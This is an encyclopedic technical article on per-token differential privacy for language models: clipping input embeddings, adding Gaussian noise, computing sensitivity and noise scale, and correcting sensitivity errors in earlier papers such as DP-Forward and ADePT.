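# Per-token differential privacy by clipping and Gaussian noise on the input embeddings of language models

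## Token embeddings and local differential privacy

Per-token differential privacy is a method for hiding the words of a text from a computer that has to process them. A language model first converts each token, which is a word or piece of a word, into a vector of numbers called an embedding. The method shortens the vector if it exceeds a set length, adds Gaussian noise to every number, and passes on only the noisy version. Differential privacy provides a mathematical limit on how much anyone who sees that version can infer about the original token. Researchers have applied the method mostly to cloud services, where people want an answer from a large model without giving its operator their text.

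### From a sentence to rows of a table

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The tokenizer, the program that splits the text, might divide the sentence "Maria has lupus" into four tokens: "Maria", "has", "lup" and "us". Common words usually stay whole, while rarer ones, such as the names of diseases, are often split into pieces.

The model holds an embedding table with one row for each token in its vocabulary. In Meta's Llama 3 8B, which anyone can download, the table has 128,256 rows of 4,096 numbers each. The rows for the four tokens are the input embeddings. No layer has yet mixed them with their context, so the row for "lup" is the same in a sentence about Maria as in a medical textbook. The 15 characters of the sentence have become 16,384 numbers, about 65 kilobytes at four bytes each. *Differentially Private and Communication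 Efficient Large Language Model Split Inference* (Gu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) puts the figure for 1,024 tokens at over 16 megabytes.

Anyone with the embedding table can identify a token from its vector by comparing the vector with every row and picking the exact match. This means going through about 525 million numbers, which a graphics processor can do in a fraction of a second. Meta publishes Llama's table with the rest of the model, and a company that keeps its model secret has the table and receives the vectors itself. BERT, an older Google model that much of this research uses, adds a position vector and a segment vector to each row, but those are also public, so an observer can subtract them. Even without the table, an eavesdropper would see the same Llama vector each time a token recurred, as in a substitution cipher.

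Running a few more layers on the user's device does not fully protect the text. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system that sends only vectors from after the first layers. The paper cites a proof that different texts always give different vectors at that stage, so in principle the vectors still determine the text. In a test with only 221 samples, a simple attack model recovered about 35% of tokens even with eight layers on the user's device.

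### Who receives the vectors

Most of the work concerns split inference, in which the user's device runs the first part of a model, often only the embedding lookup, and a server runs the rest. *What Does the Server See?* (2026) gives reasons for this split. A phone cannot hold a model with billions of parameters, and sending a medical question to the cloud as plain text exposes it. The company that owns the model also protects its intellectual property by keeping most of the model on its own machines. In Split-and-Denoise (2024), the device runs only the embedding lookup, then adds noise to the embeddings and sends them to the server, which runs every layer.

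Homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on data it cannot read, would hide the text more completely than noise, but Gu and colleagues judge it too computationally demanding for modern language models. Adding noise takes the device almost no computation, though the server then has to compute on distorted input.

These papers usually defend against an "honest-but-curious" server, whose operator runs the model correctly but may try to work out what the user wrote. Gu and colleagues assume that the operator also knows which noise mechanism the device uses, and lacks only the text and the random numbers the device drew.

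Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on specialised text, is the other setting. For example, a hospital may want to adapt a model to its patient notes but lack the hardware. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) describes the usual sequence. The client runs the first layers on its text and sends the resulting vectors to the server. The server runs its own layers, computes the error and propagates it back through them, then returns gradients, which the client uses to adjust its layers.

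A hospital that trains a language model by sending noised embeddings with clean labels still reveals the patient's notes, because the labels are the text itself, shifted by one place. The model learns to predict the next token, so if "lup" follows "has", the label for "has" is "lup". Liu and colleagues describe a U-shaped split that keeps the last layers and the labels with the client but doubles the traffic.

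### Local differential privacy

Differential privacy is a property of a randomised procedure. It concerns how the procedure's output would have varied if the input had been different. In the local version, as *Ask in the Crowd* (2026) defines it, each user perturbs the input before sending it to an untrusted server. Write M for the noising procedure, x and x′ for two inputs, and S for a set of possible outputs. M satisfies (ε, δ)-local differential privacy if

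Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ

for every choice of x, x′ and S. The two inputs can trade places, so the bound runs in both directions. Epsilon (ε), the privacy budget, limits how strongly an output can favour one input over another. With both ε and δ at zero, the output has the same distribution whatever went in. Nobody can learn anything from it, and the server cannot do anything useful with it either.

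The classic example of local differential privacy is randomised response, a survey technique that the statistician Stanley Warner published in 1965. *What Can We Learn Privately?* (Kasiviswanathan, Lee and colleagues, 2008) describes a version in which people answer a sensitive yes/no question truthfully with probability 2/3 and falsely with probability 1/3. Suppose the question is whether Maria has lupus. She answers "yes" with probability 2/3 if she has it and 1/3 if she doesn't. The ratio of these probabilities is 2, so e^ε = 2 and ε = ln 2, about 0.69, with δ = 0. Someone who put her chance of lupus at 1% should raise it to about 2% after hearing "yes".

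With a budget of ε, the respondent tells the truth with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε). This is 73% at ε = 1. At ε = 8 it is 99.97%, or about one false answer in 3,000, which barely protects a single yes/no secret. Work on language models often uses budgets of that size. Du, Yue and colleagues (2023) tested token-level budgets of 8, 16 and 24 in *DP-Forward*, a system that adds noise to BERT's internal vectors.

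Delta (δ) is the amount by which the probability of a set of outputs may exceed the bound set by ε. Gaussian noise needs a nonzero δ because a rare draw can produce an output that is far more probable under one input than under another, and no finite ε covers every such draw. Delta must still be small, because a procedure that published the raw input with probability 1 in 100,000, and pure noise otherwise, would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1e-5.

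In central differential privacy, a trusted curator collects everybody's true data and adds noise to what gets published. The inequality applies to datasets that differ in one person's record. The results are much more accurate than under local differential privacy. If 1,000 people answer the lupus question at ε = ln 2, a curator who counts the true answers and adds suitable noise to the total has a standard error of about 2 people. With randomised response the standard error is about 45, because each respondent adds their own noise.

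DP-SGD, the standard method for private training, normally gives a central guarantee. The trainer clips the gradients and adds noise to them, which protects the training examples from people who later see the model, but the trainer still reads all the data. This doesn't help a user who wants privacy from the server's operator. Split inference also can't average out the noise over many people's data. Noise partly cancels across 1,000 survey answers, but in split inference the model receives only one noisy copy of one sentence.

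Once the device has added the noise, no computation on the result can weaken the privacy bound unless it uses the private text again. This property, called post-processing, holds because each set of final results corresponds to the set of noised vectors that lead to it, and the inequality already covers every set of noised vectors. The server can therefore run all of its layers, generate an answer, or mount any attack on the noised vectors without changing ε.

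The proviso matters for transformers, the family of models that includes BERT and Llama, because they contain residual connections, which carry a layer's input around the layer and add it to the output. When Du and colleagues placed noise after BERT's first attention layer, they removed the residual connection there because it would have carried the clean embeddings past the noise. The proviso also matters when training makes several passes over the data. If the user's part of the model stays frozen, the user can noise each text once and the trainer can reuse that copy in every pass without using more of the privacy budget. If that part changes, the user has to send a fresh copy each time, and every copy uses more of the budget.

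### What "per token" means

Local differential privacy requires any two inputs to be hard to tell apart after noise is added, but it doesn't specify what counts as one input. If an input is a whole text, "Maria has lupus" must be hard to distinguish from every other text, so the noise has to cover a change in all the tokens at once. Du and colleagues use this sequence-level guarantee for most of their paper, but they found that it led to poor accuracy when the user holds only the embedding layer, so they relaxed the guarantee to single tokens for that case.

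Under the token-level guarantee, two texts are neighbours if they differ in exactly one token. The mechanism must therefore produce outputs that are hard to tell apart for any two tokens in the same position. This applies to "lup" and "banana" as much as to "lup" and the first piece of "asthma". With Llama 3's vocabulary, the bound has to hold for about 8 billion pairs of tokens.

The guarantee covers texts that differ in a single token. Du and colleagues argue that this matters, even though such texts are very similar, because one token can be the whole secret, as when it is a "yes" or a "no". But a word can span several tokens. If "lupus" takes two tokens, changing the disease changes two positions, and the guarantee for the pair is weaker than for either token alone. A tokeniser that keeps words whole would make the same guarantee apply to words.

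Critics have objected to both large and small units of protection. *The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy* (2022) notes that treating any two inputs as neighbours often makes it hard to get acceptable accuracy. Hu, Habernal and colleagues (2023), in *Differentially Private Natural Language Models*, point out that somebody who contributes thousands of words may remain identifiable even when each word is protected. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) argues that language has no universal unit of sensitive information, because protecting an entire conversation takes prohibitive noise, while the context can still reveal words that are protected one at a time. If Maria's next sentence mentions her rheumatologist, a reader needs little information about the word "lupus" to guess it. The token is perhaps best seen as a practical compromise,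 since the model already uses it and it keeps the noise manageable.

### The mechanism and its history

The mechanism fits on one line:

ẽ = clip(e, C) + N(0, σ²I)

Here e is a token's input embedding. The clip step shrinks e to length C, the clipping bound, if it is longer than that, and keeps its direction. N(0, σ²I) is noise drawn independently for each of the 4,096 coordinates from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the noise scale. The device sends ẽ and keeps e. For "Maria has lupus" it does this once for each of the four tokens, with fresh noise each time. Two clipped vectors can be at most 2C apart, and the guarantee is stronger when σ is larger relative to that distance.

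In an earlier version of this idea, *Privacy- and Utility-Preserving Textual Analysis via Calibrated Multivariate Perturbations*, Feyisetan, Drake and colleagues (2019) added noise to word vectors and then replaced each noisy vector with the nearest word in the dictionary, so that the output was text again. For example, "lupus" might become "arthritis". They rejected ordinary local differential privacy as impractical because it gives every word a non-negligible chance of becoming any other, however unrelated. Instead, they used metric differential privacy, a weaker guarantee first developed for location data, in which the exponent ε is multiplied by the distance between the two inputs.

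For example, if "lupus" were at distance 1 from "arthritis" and distance 4 from "bicycle", then at ε = 2 an output could be at most 7.4 times as likely under "lupus" as under "arthritis", but almost 3,000 times as likely under "lupus" as under "bicycle". Hu and colleagues give a sensible reason for this relaxation. Someone who writes "I will arrive at 2:00 pm" wants 2:00 pm to be hard to distinguish from 4:00 pm, but doesn't need it to be hard to distinguish from 100:00 pm.

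*Differentially Private Representation for NLP* (Lyu, He and Li, 2020) kept the ordinary local definition but sent a noisy vector representing the user's text instead of a word. Neighbouring texts differed in at most one word. The method scaled every coordinate to between 0 and 1 and added Laplace noise, assuming a sensitivity of 1. That is correct for a single coordinate, but changing one word can change every coordinate, and for a vector of 768 numbers, the size BERT-Base uses, the total change can reach 768. A stated privacy budget of 1 may therefore be as weak as a budget of 768. *Private Language Models via Truncated Laplacian Mechanism* (2024) reports that a 2021 paper identified a critical privacy flaw in work by Lyu's group, and that ADePT, a text-rewriting method from the same period, proved not to be differentially private. Clipping the length of the whole vector avoids the sensitivity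 mistake.

The token-level variant in *DP-Forward* introduced Gaussian noise. Du and colleagues scale each token's row to length C and add the noise directly after the input layer, but they state the sensitivity as C, half the 2C that later papers use. *Forget What's Sensitive, Remember What Matters* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applied this mechanism to fine-tuning on a series of tasks and gave each token its own privacy budget, between 1 and 10, according to how sensitive the token seemed.

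The 2026 papers are again about split inference. Gu and colleagues present clipping and Gaussian noise as the standard method, then replace it with one that compresses each vector and randomly rounds its coordinates to a few levels, which reduces the data the device must send. *SpliTEE* (2026) moves the boundary between trusted and untrusted hardware into the data centre. A trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area that outsiders cannot read, adds the noise before handing the heavy computation to a faster, untrusted graphics processor. Without noise, an attack model could reconstruct prompts with almost 80% accuracy. Accumulating floating-point errors limit how much noise this design can add.

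*DP-MIND* (October 2026) still adds metric noise to token embeddings, and its formula has no clipping step. Du and colleagues mention metric budgets as high as 175, but Feyisetan and colleagues warn that the metric ε is in general not comparable with the ordinary ε, because its meaning changes with the distances in the embedding space.

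## Clipping an embedding to a fixed length

How well Gaussian noise hides a token depends on the distance between the clean vectors divided by the noise's standard deviation, σ. Suppose an observer knows that a noised vector came from one of two equally likely tokens and guesses the one whose clean vector is closer. With σ = 1, the observer is right 52% of the time if the clean vectors are 0.1 apart, 84% if they are 2 apart, and practically always if they are 100 apart. Multiplying both the distance and σ by ten doesn't change these percentages.

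Differential privacy has to hold for the worst pair of inputs, so the device needs an upper limit on the distance between any two embedding vectors, called the sensitivity, before it can choose the noise scale σ. Training does not cap the length of the vectors in an embedding table, so most designs add a cap.

### The formula and the 2C bound

For an embedding e and a clipping bound C,

clip(e, C) = e · min(1, C/‖e‖)

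where ‖e‖ is the Euclidean length of e, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. If e is no longer than C, the ratio C/‖e‖ is at least 1, the minimum is 1, and the vector passes through unchanged. If e is longer, every coordinate is multiplied by C/‖e‖, which brings the length to exactly C.

Now take any two clipped vectors, a and b. The triangle inequality says that the length of a sum never exceeds the sum of the lengths. Applied to a and −b, it gives

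‖a − b‖ ≤ ‖a‖ + ‖b‖ ≤ C + C = 2C.

Clipping puts every vector inside a ball of radius C, so two clipped vectors are at most 2C apart, the ball's diameter. Vectors of length C that point in opposite directions are exactly 2C apart, so no smaller bound holds for every pair.

With C = 1 in two dimensions, the vector (3, 4) has length 5, so clipping multiplies it by 0.2 and gives (0.6, 0.8). The vector (0.3, −0.4) has length 0.5 and stays as it is. Clipping reduces the distance between them from 5.16 to 1.24. The vector (−3, −4) becomes (−0.6, −0.8), which is 2 away from (0.6, 0.8), the largest distance possible after clipping. With Gaussian noise of σ = 1, an observer guessing which of two equally likely tokens produced a noisy embedding will therefore be right at most 84% of the time, whatever the original vectors were.

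Gu and colleagues express the privacy guarantee of clipping plus Gaussian noise as the ratio μ = 2C/σ, where C is the maximum length of a clipped embedding and σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate. The ratio does not depend on the number of coordinates, because two clipped embeddings can be at most 2C apart whether they have two coordinates or 4,096.

Clipping alone hides almost nothing, because an observer who has the embedding table can clip every row in the same way and look for the match. Two tokens become indistinguishable only if their rows point in exactly the same direction, as (3, 4) and (6, 8) do.

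### Clipping compared with normalising

Normalising rescales every vector to length C, so it stretches short vectors as well as shrinking long ones. It replaces e with e · C/‖e‖, without the minimum in the clipping formula. The bound is again 2C, by the same proof. In the example above, (0.3, −0.4) would become (0.6, −0.8).

Du and colleagues describe both clipping and normalising, and chose normalising for their experiments mainly because it makes accuracy less dependent on the choice of C. When C doubles, the noise and every normalised vector double too, but a clipped vector that was already shorter than C stays the same size, so the noise becomes larger relative to it. They add that normalising stabilises training and helps against overfitting.

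Normalising discards the length of each row, which carries information. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, looked for "glitch tokens", which are in a model's vocabulary but hardly ever appeared in its training data. If a model has separate input and output tables, training barely changes the input row of a token that never comes up, so the row stays near its small starting value or decays towards zero. In most of the models they examined, the distribution of lengths had a separate peak close to zero. In OLMo 7B, an open model whose training data are public, the length of a token's input row rose with how many times the token had appeared in training, over ten orders of magnitude. Bollegala, Otake and colleagues (2023), in *A Neighbourhood-Aware Differential Privacy Mechanism for Static Word Embeddings*, cite a similar relation between length and frequency in older word vectors.

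Normalising removes the information an embedding's length carries about how common its token is. At C = 1, it also scales up a row of length 0.01 a hundredfold, turning what may be leftover random values into a full-sized vector. A row of exact zeros cannot be normalised because it has no direction. These cases probably matter little in practice, since such tokens are rare in real text. Land and Bartolo confirmed 556 under-trained tokens in Llama 3 8B, less than half a percent of its vocabulary.

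The effect of losing the length is harder to judge. Llama rescales the input to its first attention layer, so that layer receives little information besides the embedding's direction. But the residual connection carries the original embedding past the layer, and the embedding's length determines how large it is relative to what the layers add to it.

Gu and colleagues' quantiser needs a separate limit on each coordinate. To match a clipping bound C in d dimensions, every coordinate must lie between −C/√d and C/√d. With C = 1 and d = 4,096, the limit is 1/64, or about 0.016. The allowed region is then a cube inside the ball of radius C, with its corners on the surface, so the largest distance between two allowed vectors is still 2C. The cube is far more restrictive for vectors with most of their length in a few coordinates. In this case, a vector with one coordinate of 1 and zeros elsewhere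 fits in the ball but would lose 98% of its length when clipped to the cube.

### Is clipping necessary?

The privacy proof needs a bound on the distance between two possible inputs, and a fixed public embedding table already has one because it is finite. For such a table, Zhan and colleagues, who clip each embedding and set the noise from 2C, are not quite right to call a bounded length "a necessary condition for satisfying DP guarantees".

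*SpliTEE* argues that a token's embedding can only be one of the rows in the table, so the sensitivity is the largest distance between any two rows, which can be computed from the table. For Llama 3's 8 billion pairs of tokens, this takes about 34 trillion multiplications, or under a minute on a modern graphics processor, and only needs repeating if the table changes. Bollegala and colleagues also measure the sensitivity from the table and add Gaussian noise without clipping. Their definition of privacy is narrower because it treats two words as neighbours only if they are close in the embedding space, so their bound is not meant to make "lupus" hard to tell from "banana".

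*Private Language Models via Truncated Laplacian Mechanism* explains that clipping bounds an embedding's length so that noise can give a privacy guarantee. It also treats the embeddings of the whole vocabulary as public, but does not make the connection that the bound could then be measured from them.

The measured distance can be much smaller than 2C. For example, in a table with rows (10, 0), (10, 1) and (10, −1), the largest distance between rows is 2. Leaving all three unchanged requires a clipping bound of about 10.05, which gives a sensitivity of 20.1 and about ten times the noise the table requires. Clipping to C = 1 doesn't help, because it reduces the largest distance to about 0.2 while the noise is still scaled to a distance of 2. Both bounds are inefficient because the rows share a large common part that carries no information about the token. The device could subtract the average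 row, (10, 0), before clipping, and the server could add it back afterwards, since the average of a public table is public. With C = 1, the largest distance would then be exactly 2C. The gain on a real model depends on how much its rows have in common.

Clipping still has advantages, for example when fine-tuning changes the embedding table. The largest distance between embeddings then changes too, and would have to be measured again after every update. Worse, if the table was trained on private text, the distance depends on that text, so a noise scale set from it could leak information about the text. Du and colleagues point out that their row-wise bound holds whether or not the embedding layer is updated.

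Outliers are another reason to clip. Suppose that ten rows of Llama's table had length 5 and the other 128,246 had length at most 1. The largest distance between two embeddings could be as much as 10, and the noise on every token would have to be scaled to it. Clipping at C = 1 reduces the sensitivity to 2 and the noise to a fifth, but distorts the embeddings of those ten tokens.

Clipping also gives a bound that does not depend on the embedding table. The device can enforce it one vector at a time, and the same σ works for any model. Clipping on the device protects against a malicious operator, who could otherwise send a table with rows so far apart that noise with a σ fixed in advance would no longer hide which row was used.

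After even one layer, a token's vector depends on the whole text, so nobody can list all its possible values as they can with the embedding table. Something else has to limit the distance between vectors, though it need not be clipping. *SpliTEE* uses the model's existing normalisation layers, which rescale a vector of d numbers to length at most √d (64 for d = 4,096) and then multiply each coordinate by a learned weight. The paper again uses the triangle inequality to prove that the sensitivity is at most 2√d times the 4-norm of the weights (the fourth root of the sum of their fourth powers). This bound is valid but loose. If every weight is 1 and d = 4,096, two outputs can be at most 128 apart, but the formula gives 1,024. Replacing the 4-norm with the largest absolute weight would also give a valid bound that is never looser, and in this example it would cut the noise by a factor of eight.

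### Choosing C

At a given privacy level, σ is proportional to C, so C matters only relative to the lengths of the embeddings. The table shows the clipped lengths of three token embeddings, originally of length 0.5, 1 and 2, as fractions of C. The higher the fraction, the more the token stands out from the noise.

| Clipping bound C | Token of length 0.5 | Token of length 1 | Token of length 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
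| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

As long as every vector is longer than C, changing C has no real effect. Going from C = 0.5 to C = 0.25 would halve both the three clipped vectors and the noise, so the server could undo the change by doubling what it receives. This is why normalising amounts to clipping with a very small C and then rescaling.

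At C = 4, all three tokens pass through unchanged, but the device scales its noise to a distance of 8, even though no two of them can be more than 4 apart. The extra noise gives the tokens more privacy than the stated budget implies, so the budget is a poor guide to the tradeoff between privacy and accuracy. A design with a loose C and a budget of 10 may protect its users as well as one with a tight C and a much smaller budget, and lose just as much accuracy.

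If C is too small, clipping erases the differences in length between embeddings. At C = 0.5, the three tokens' embeddings differ only in direction, so the server could not distinguish two that pointed the same way, even without noise.

A value of C between these extremes leaves some tokens with a weaker signal than others. At C = 1, the token of length 0.5 is half as long as the others after clipping but receives the same noise. If embedding lengths in Llama rise with token frequency, as Land and Bartolo found in OLMo, a fragment such as "lup" would probably have a shorter embedding than "has". The noise would then hide "lup" better than the guarantee requires, and the model would have more trouble reading it. Protecting rare tokens more than common ones is arguably right for privacy, but it makes a medical question harder to answer when the answer depends on that fragment.

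A reasonable starting point is to set C near the median length of the rows in the embedding table, or at a high percentile if length seems to matter to the model. The device must set C from this public table and not from the user's own text. If it used the longest vector in each message, the noise scale would vary with the message, and the server could learn from the size of the noise which tokens the message might contain.

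### Clipping after the noise

Some systems shorten the vector after adding the noise, which serves a different purpose from clipping it beforehand. *Split-and-Denoise* (Mai, Yan and colleagues, 2024) adds noise to the unclipped embedding and then clips the result to the greatest length that a clean embedding can have, because very long noisy vectors make it harder for a later model to remove the noise. This step is post-processing, so it doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, but it doesn't limit the sensitivity either. For example, if two tokens have embeddings (100, 0) and (−100, 0) and the noise has σ = 1, shortening the noisy vector to length 1 leaves it very close to (1, 0) or (−1, 0), which reveals the token.

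Split-and-Denoise does not need a prior bound on the embeddings because it uses metric differential privacy, in which the exponent in the guarantee grows with the distance between the inputs. Converting its metric budget to an ordinary ε does require a maximum distance between embeddings. For example, if no two embeddings are more than 2 apart, a metric budget of 5 gives an ordinary ε of at most 10.

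### Two errors in the sensitivity

Changing one token can move its clipped row from one side of the ball of radius C to the other, so the sensitivity is 2C. Some published work gets this wrong even when it clips or normalises the embeddings. Du and colleagues correctly use 2C for whole texts, but halve it to C for single tokens, reasoning that changing a token affects only one row.

The token-level guarantee covers swapping one token for another, so both texts have a full-length row in that position, and the two rows can differ by up to 2C. A sensitivity of C would be right if neighbouring texts differed by blanking out a token, so that its row became all zeros. A similar convention is common in DP-SGD, where one dataset contains a person's record and the other leaves it out. The same factor of two is missing from the paper's second token-level design, which adds the noise inside the first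 attention layer. That design multiplies the rows by a weight matrix, and the paper bounds the resulting change by C times the most the matrix can stretch a vector, but the change can be twice as large.

Halving the sensitivity halves the noise and more than doubles the actual ε. Under the exact condition for Gaussian noise with δ = 1e-5, a budget of 10 requires σ to be half the sensitivity, so taking the sensitivity as C gives σ = C/2. Two opposite rows clipped to length C are 2C apart, which is 4σ instead of the intended 2σ, and the actual ε is about 24.4. For a nominal budget of 8, the smallest that Du and colleagues tested, the worst case is about 19. These figures assume that the embedding table contains two rows pointing in opposite directions. If the furthest rows were at right angles, the distance would be about 1.41C, and a nominal 10 would be about 15.5. The accuracy they measured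 at each noise level is still valid, but the privacy guarantee at that level is weaker than the one stated.

The other error is why *ADePT* (2021), a text-rewriting method from Amazon's Alexa group, is not differentially private. The method turns a sentence into a vector, clips the vector, adds noise and decodes the result into new text. *When differential privacy meets NLP* (Habernal, 2021) identified the error in the paper's claimed privacy proof.

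ADePT clips the Euclidean length, as in the formula above, but adds Laplace noise instead of Gaussian noise. The privacy of Laplace noise depends on the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates. The paper gives the maximum of this sum as 2C too, but Habernal's counterexample shows that it can be larger, even in two dimensions. The vectors (2C/3, 2C/3) and (−2C/3, −2C/3) have length 0.94C, so clipping doesn't change them. Their coordinates differ by 4C/3 each, which adds up to 8C/3. The bound on the probability ratio for this pair is then e^(4ε/3) instead of e^ε.

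In n dimensions the true sensitivity is 2C√n. The worst case is a vector that spreads its length evenly over all its coordinates. With C = 1 and 4,096 dimensions, each coordinate of such a vector is 1/64, so its Euclidean length is 1 and its coordinates sum to 64. A nominal ε of 1 could therefore be as much as 64. The ADePT paper does not give the dimension of its vectors, so Habernal assumed between 32 and 1,024, which makes the true sensitivity about 6 to 32 times the stated one. He also simulated 10,000 random vectors and counted the pairs that lay further apart than the noise allowed for. At 32 dimensions, almost every pair did, unless the vectors were already concentrated near zero.

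Habernal suggested either clipping by the sum of absolute values or scaling the noise to 2C√n, and expected both to reduce accuracy because they need much more noise. *DP-BART for Privatized Text Rewriting under Local Differential Privacy* (2023) used the second method when it rebuilt ADePT as a baseline. Gaussian noise needs neither change, because its privacy depends on Euclidean distance, which the original clipping already limits.

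## Calculating the noise scale from the privacy budget

After clipping, two embeddings are at most 2C apart. The device calculates the noise scale σ from that distance, the privacy budget ε and δ. Researchers use two formulas. The older formula can be worked out on a pocket calculator, but its proof only covers ε up to 1, and at δ = 1e-5 it gives too little noise once ε exceeds about 8.4. The newer formula is exact for every ε and takes a few lines of code. Both are based on the privacy loss of a single output.

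### The privacy loss of one output

Suppose the device adds noise to the embedding of "lup" and the server receives the vector y. The privacy loss of y, measured against "banana", is the natural logarithm of the ratio between two probability densities:

L(y) = ln( p(y | lup) / p(y | banana) )

If the loss is 0, y is equally likely under both tokens and doesn't help the server tell them apart. If it is 2, y is e² (about 7.4) times as likely under "lup" as under the other token. If it is negative, y is more likely under the wrong token. The budget ε limits this loss, and δ allows for the rare outputs that exceed the limit.

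Write a for the clipped embedding of "lup", b for that of "banana" and D for the distance between them. The density of y under "lup" is proportional to exp(−‖y − a‖²/2σ²), and under "banana" it is the same with b in place of a. Dividing one by the other and taking the logarithm gives

L(y) = (‖y − b‖² − ‖y − a‖²) / 2σ².

The device made y by adding a noise vector z to a, so y − a is z, and y − b is (a − b) + z. When the squares are multiplied out, ‖z‖² cancels and leaves

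L = D²/2σ² + z·(a − b)/σ².

The first term is a fixed number. The second contains the sum of 4,096 independent normal numbers, each multiplied by one coordinate of a − b. Such a sum is itself normal, with mean 0 and variance σ²D², and dividing it by σ² brings the variance to D²/σ². The privacy loss of Gaussian noise is therefore normal, with mean D²/2σ² and variance D²/σ². For two embeddings at the maximum distance of 2C, with μ = 2C/σ, this becomes

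L ~ N(μ²/2, μ²).

*Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (Balle and Wang, 2018) gives the same result in the form N(η, 2η), where η is the mean.

The dimension no longer appears in the calculation because noise at right angles to the line between a and b adds the same amount to the squared distance to each, so it cancels. Of the noise in the 4,096 numbers the device draws, only the part along that line makes "lup" harder to tell apart from "banana". The rest makes it harder to tell apart from tokens in other directions.

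When C = 1 and σ = 1, μ is 2. If the embedding of "lup" is (1, 0, …, 0) and the other token's is (−1, 0, …, 0), the loss is 2 + 2z₁, where z₁ is the noise on the first coordinate. If z₁ is 0, the loss is 2. If z₁ is 1, the loss is 4, and the output is about 55 times as likely under "lup" as under the other token. If z₁ is −1, the output lies halfway between the two embeddings, so the loss is 0. The loss exceeds 10 only when z₁ exceeds 4, which happens for about one token in 32,000.

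### The classical formula

A simple way to guarantee (ε, δ)-differential privacy is to choose σ so that the loss exceeds ε with probability at most δ. Since the loss is normal, that probability is the chance that a standard normal number exceeds

t = ε/μ − μ/2.

No elementary formula gives the tail of a normal distribution, so the classical proof replaces it with an upper bound, e^(−t²/2)/(t√(2π)). Write σ = c·2C/ε, where c is the constant to be found. Then μ = ε/c and t = c − ε/(2c), and squaring gives

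t² = c² − ε + ε²/(4c²).

The proof uses the assumption that ε is at most 1 twice. It ensures that t is at least 1, so the t in the denominator of the tail bound can safely go. It also limits the damage from the −ε term, which makes t smaller and the tail fatter. For ε up to 1 the last two terms together lower t² by at most 8/9, and the proof covers this by raising a constant inside a logarithm from about 0.8 to 1.25. The result is

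σ = 2C·√(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε.

The noise scale is σ = 2C√(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε. With δ = 1e-5 the square root is 4.845, so σ is 9.69C/ε. Cynthia Dwork and Aaron Roth published this version of the formula in 2014. An earlier version, from 2006, has 2 in place of 1.25 and gives slightly more noise.

The −ε term keeps growing above ε = 1, and no fixed constant can compensate for it. At ε = 10 the formula gives t = 3.81, and the loss exceeds 10 with probability 6.9e-5, almost seven times the intended δ. *Reviewing and Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2019) proves that any formula that multiplies 2C/ε by a function of δ must fail once ε is large enough. The classical formula fails above ε = 8.43 at δ = 1e-5, and above ε = 7.47 at δ = 1e-3.

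The reason is that if σ shrinks in proportion to 1/ε, μ grows in proportion to ε, and the average loss, μ²/2, grows with the square of ε. Under the classical formula the average loss is ε²/47, so beyond ε = 47 more than half of all outputs have a loss above ε. To keep the average below ε, μ must stay under √(2ε), so σ must be at least 2C/√(2ε). Balle and Wang proved this limit for any δ of practical interest. As ε grows, the rate at which the noise can fall therefore slows toward 1/√ε. Raising the budget from 10 to 20 allows a 42% cut in the noise, rather than 50%.

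### The exact condition

Requiring the loss to stay below ε except with probability δ is stricter than the definition of differential privacy. The definition compares the probability of a set of outputs under one token with e^ε times its probability under the other, and δ has to cover only the difference. The set that makes the difference largest contains every output whose loss is above ε, because adding any other output would reduce it. Under "lup" this set has probability Φ(μ/2 − ε/μ), where Φ(t) is the chance that a standard normal number is at most t. Under "banana" it has probability Φ(−μ/2 − ε/μ). The smallest valid δ is therefore

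δ = Φ(μ/2 − ε/μ) − e^ε·Φ(−μ/2 − ε/μ).

Balle and Wang proved that Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy for a pair of embeddings if and only if δ ≥ Φ(μ/2 − ε/μ) − e^ε Φ(−μ/2 − ε/μ), where μ is the distance between the embeddings divided by σ and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. They also proved that the right-hand side increases with μ, so if the condition holds for a pair 2C apart, it holds for every closer pair.

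For μ = 2 and ε = 10, the first term is Φ(−4) = 3.17e-5, and the second is e^10 × Φ(−6) = 22,026 × 9.87e-10 = 2.17e-5. The difference is 0.99e-5, so σ = C gives a privacy budget of ε = 10 at δ = 1e-5. Using the first term alone would make δ more than three times too large.

Nobody can rearrange the condition to give σ directly, but because δ falls steadily as σ rises, bisection finds it quickly. The method starts with one σ that is too small and one that is too large, tests the midpoint and keeps the half that contains the answer. For ε = 4 and δ = 1e-5, a search could start between 1C and 3C:

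| σ tested | δ at this σ | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 2C | 4.7e-5 | more noise |
| 2.5C | 2.9e-7 | less noise |
| 2.25C | 4.2e-6 | less noise |
| 2.125C | 1.4e-5 | more noise |

The noise scale σ now lies between 2.125C and 2.25C. Ten more halvings narrow it down to within about 0.0001C, giving σ = 2.16C to two decimal places. The device needs to do this calculation only once for each budget, since σ does not depend on the text.

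For devices that cannot evaluate Φ accurately, Zhao and colleagues derived formulas that always give slightly more noise than necessary. The simplest uses only square roots and a logarithm and holds at any ε. At ε = 10 and δ = 1e-5, it gives a noise scale of 1.08C, when 1.00C is enough.

The next table compares the classical and exact scales at δ = 1e-5. The last column shows the δ that the classical noise actually achieves.

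| ε | Classical σ | Exact σ | Actual δ with the classical σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.69C | 7.46C | 4.1e-8 |
| 4 | 2.42C | 2.16C | 6.8e-7 |
| 8 | 1.21C | 1.20C | 8.0e-6 |
| 10 | 0.97C | 1.00C | 2.3e-5 |
| 20 | 0.48C | 0.58C | 1.5e-3 |

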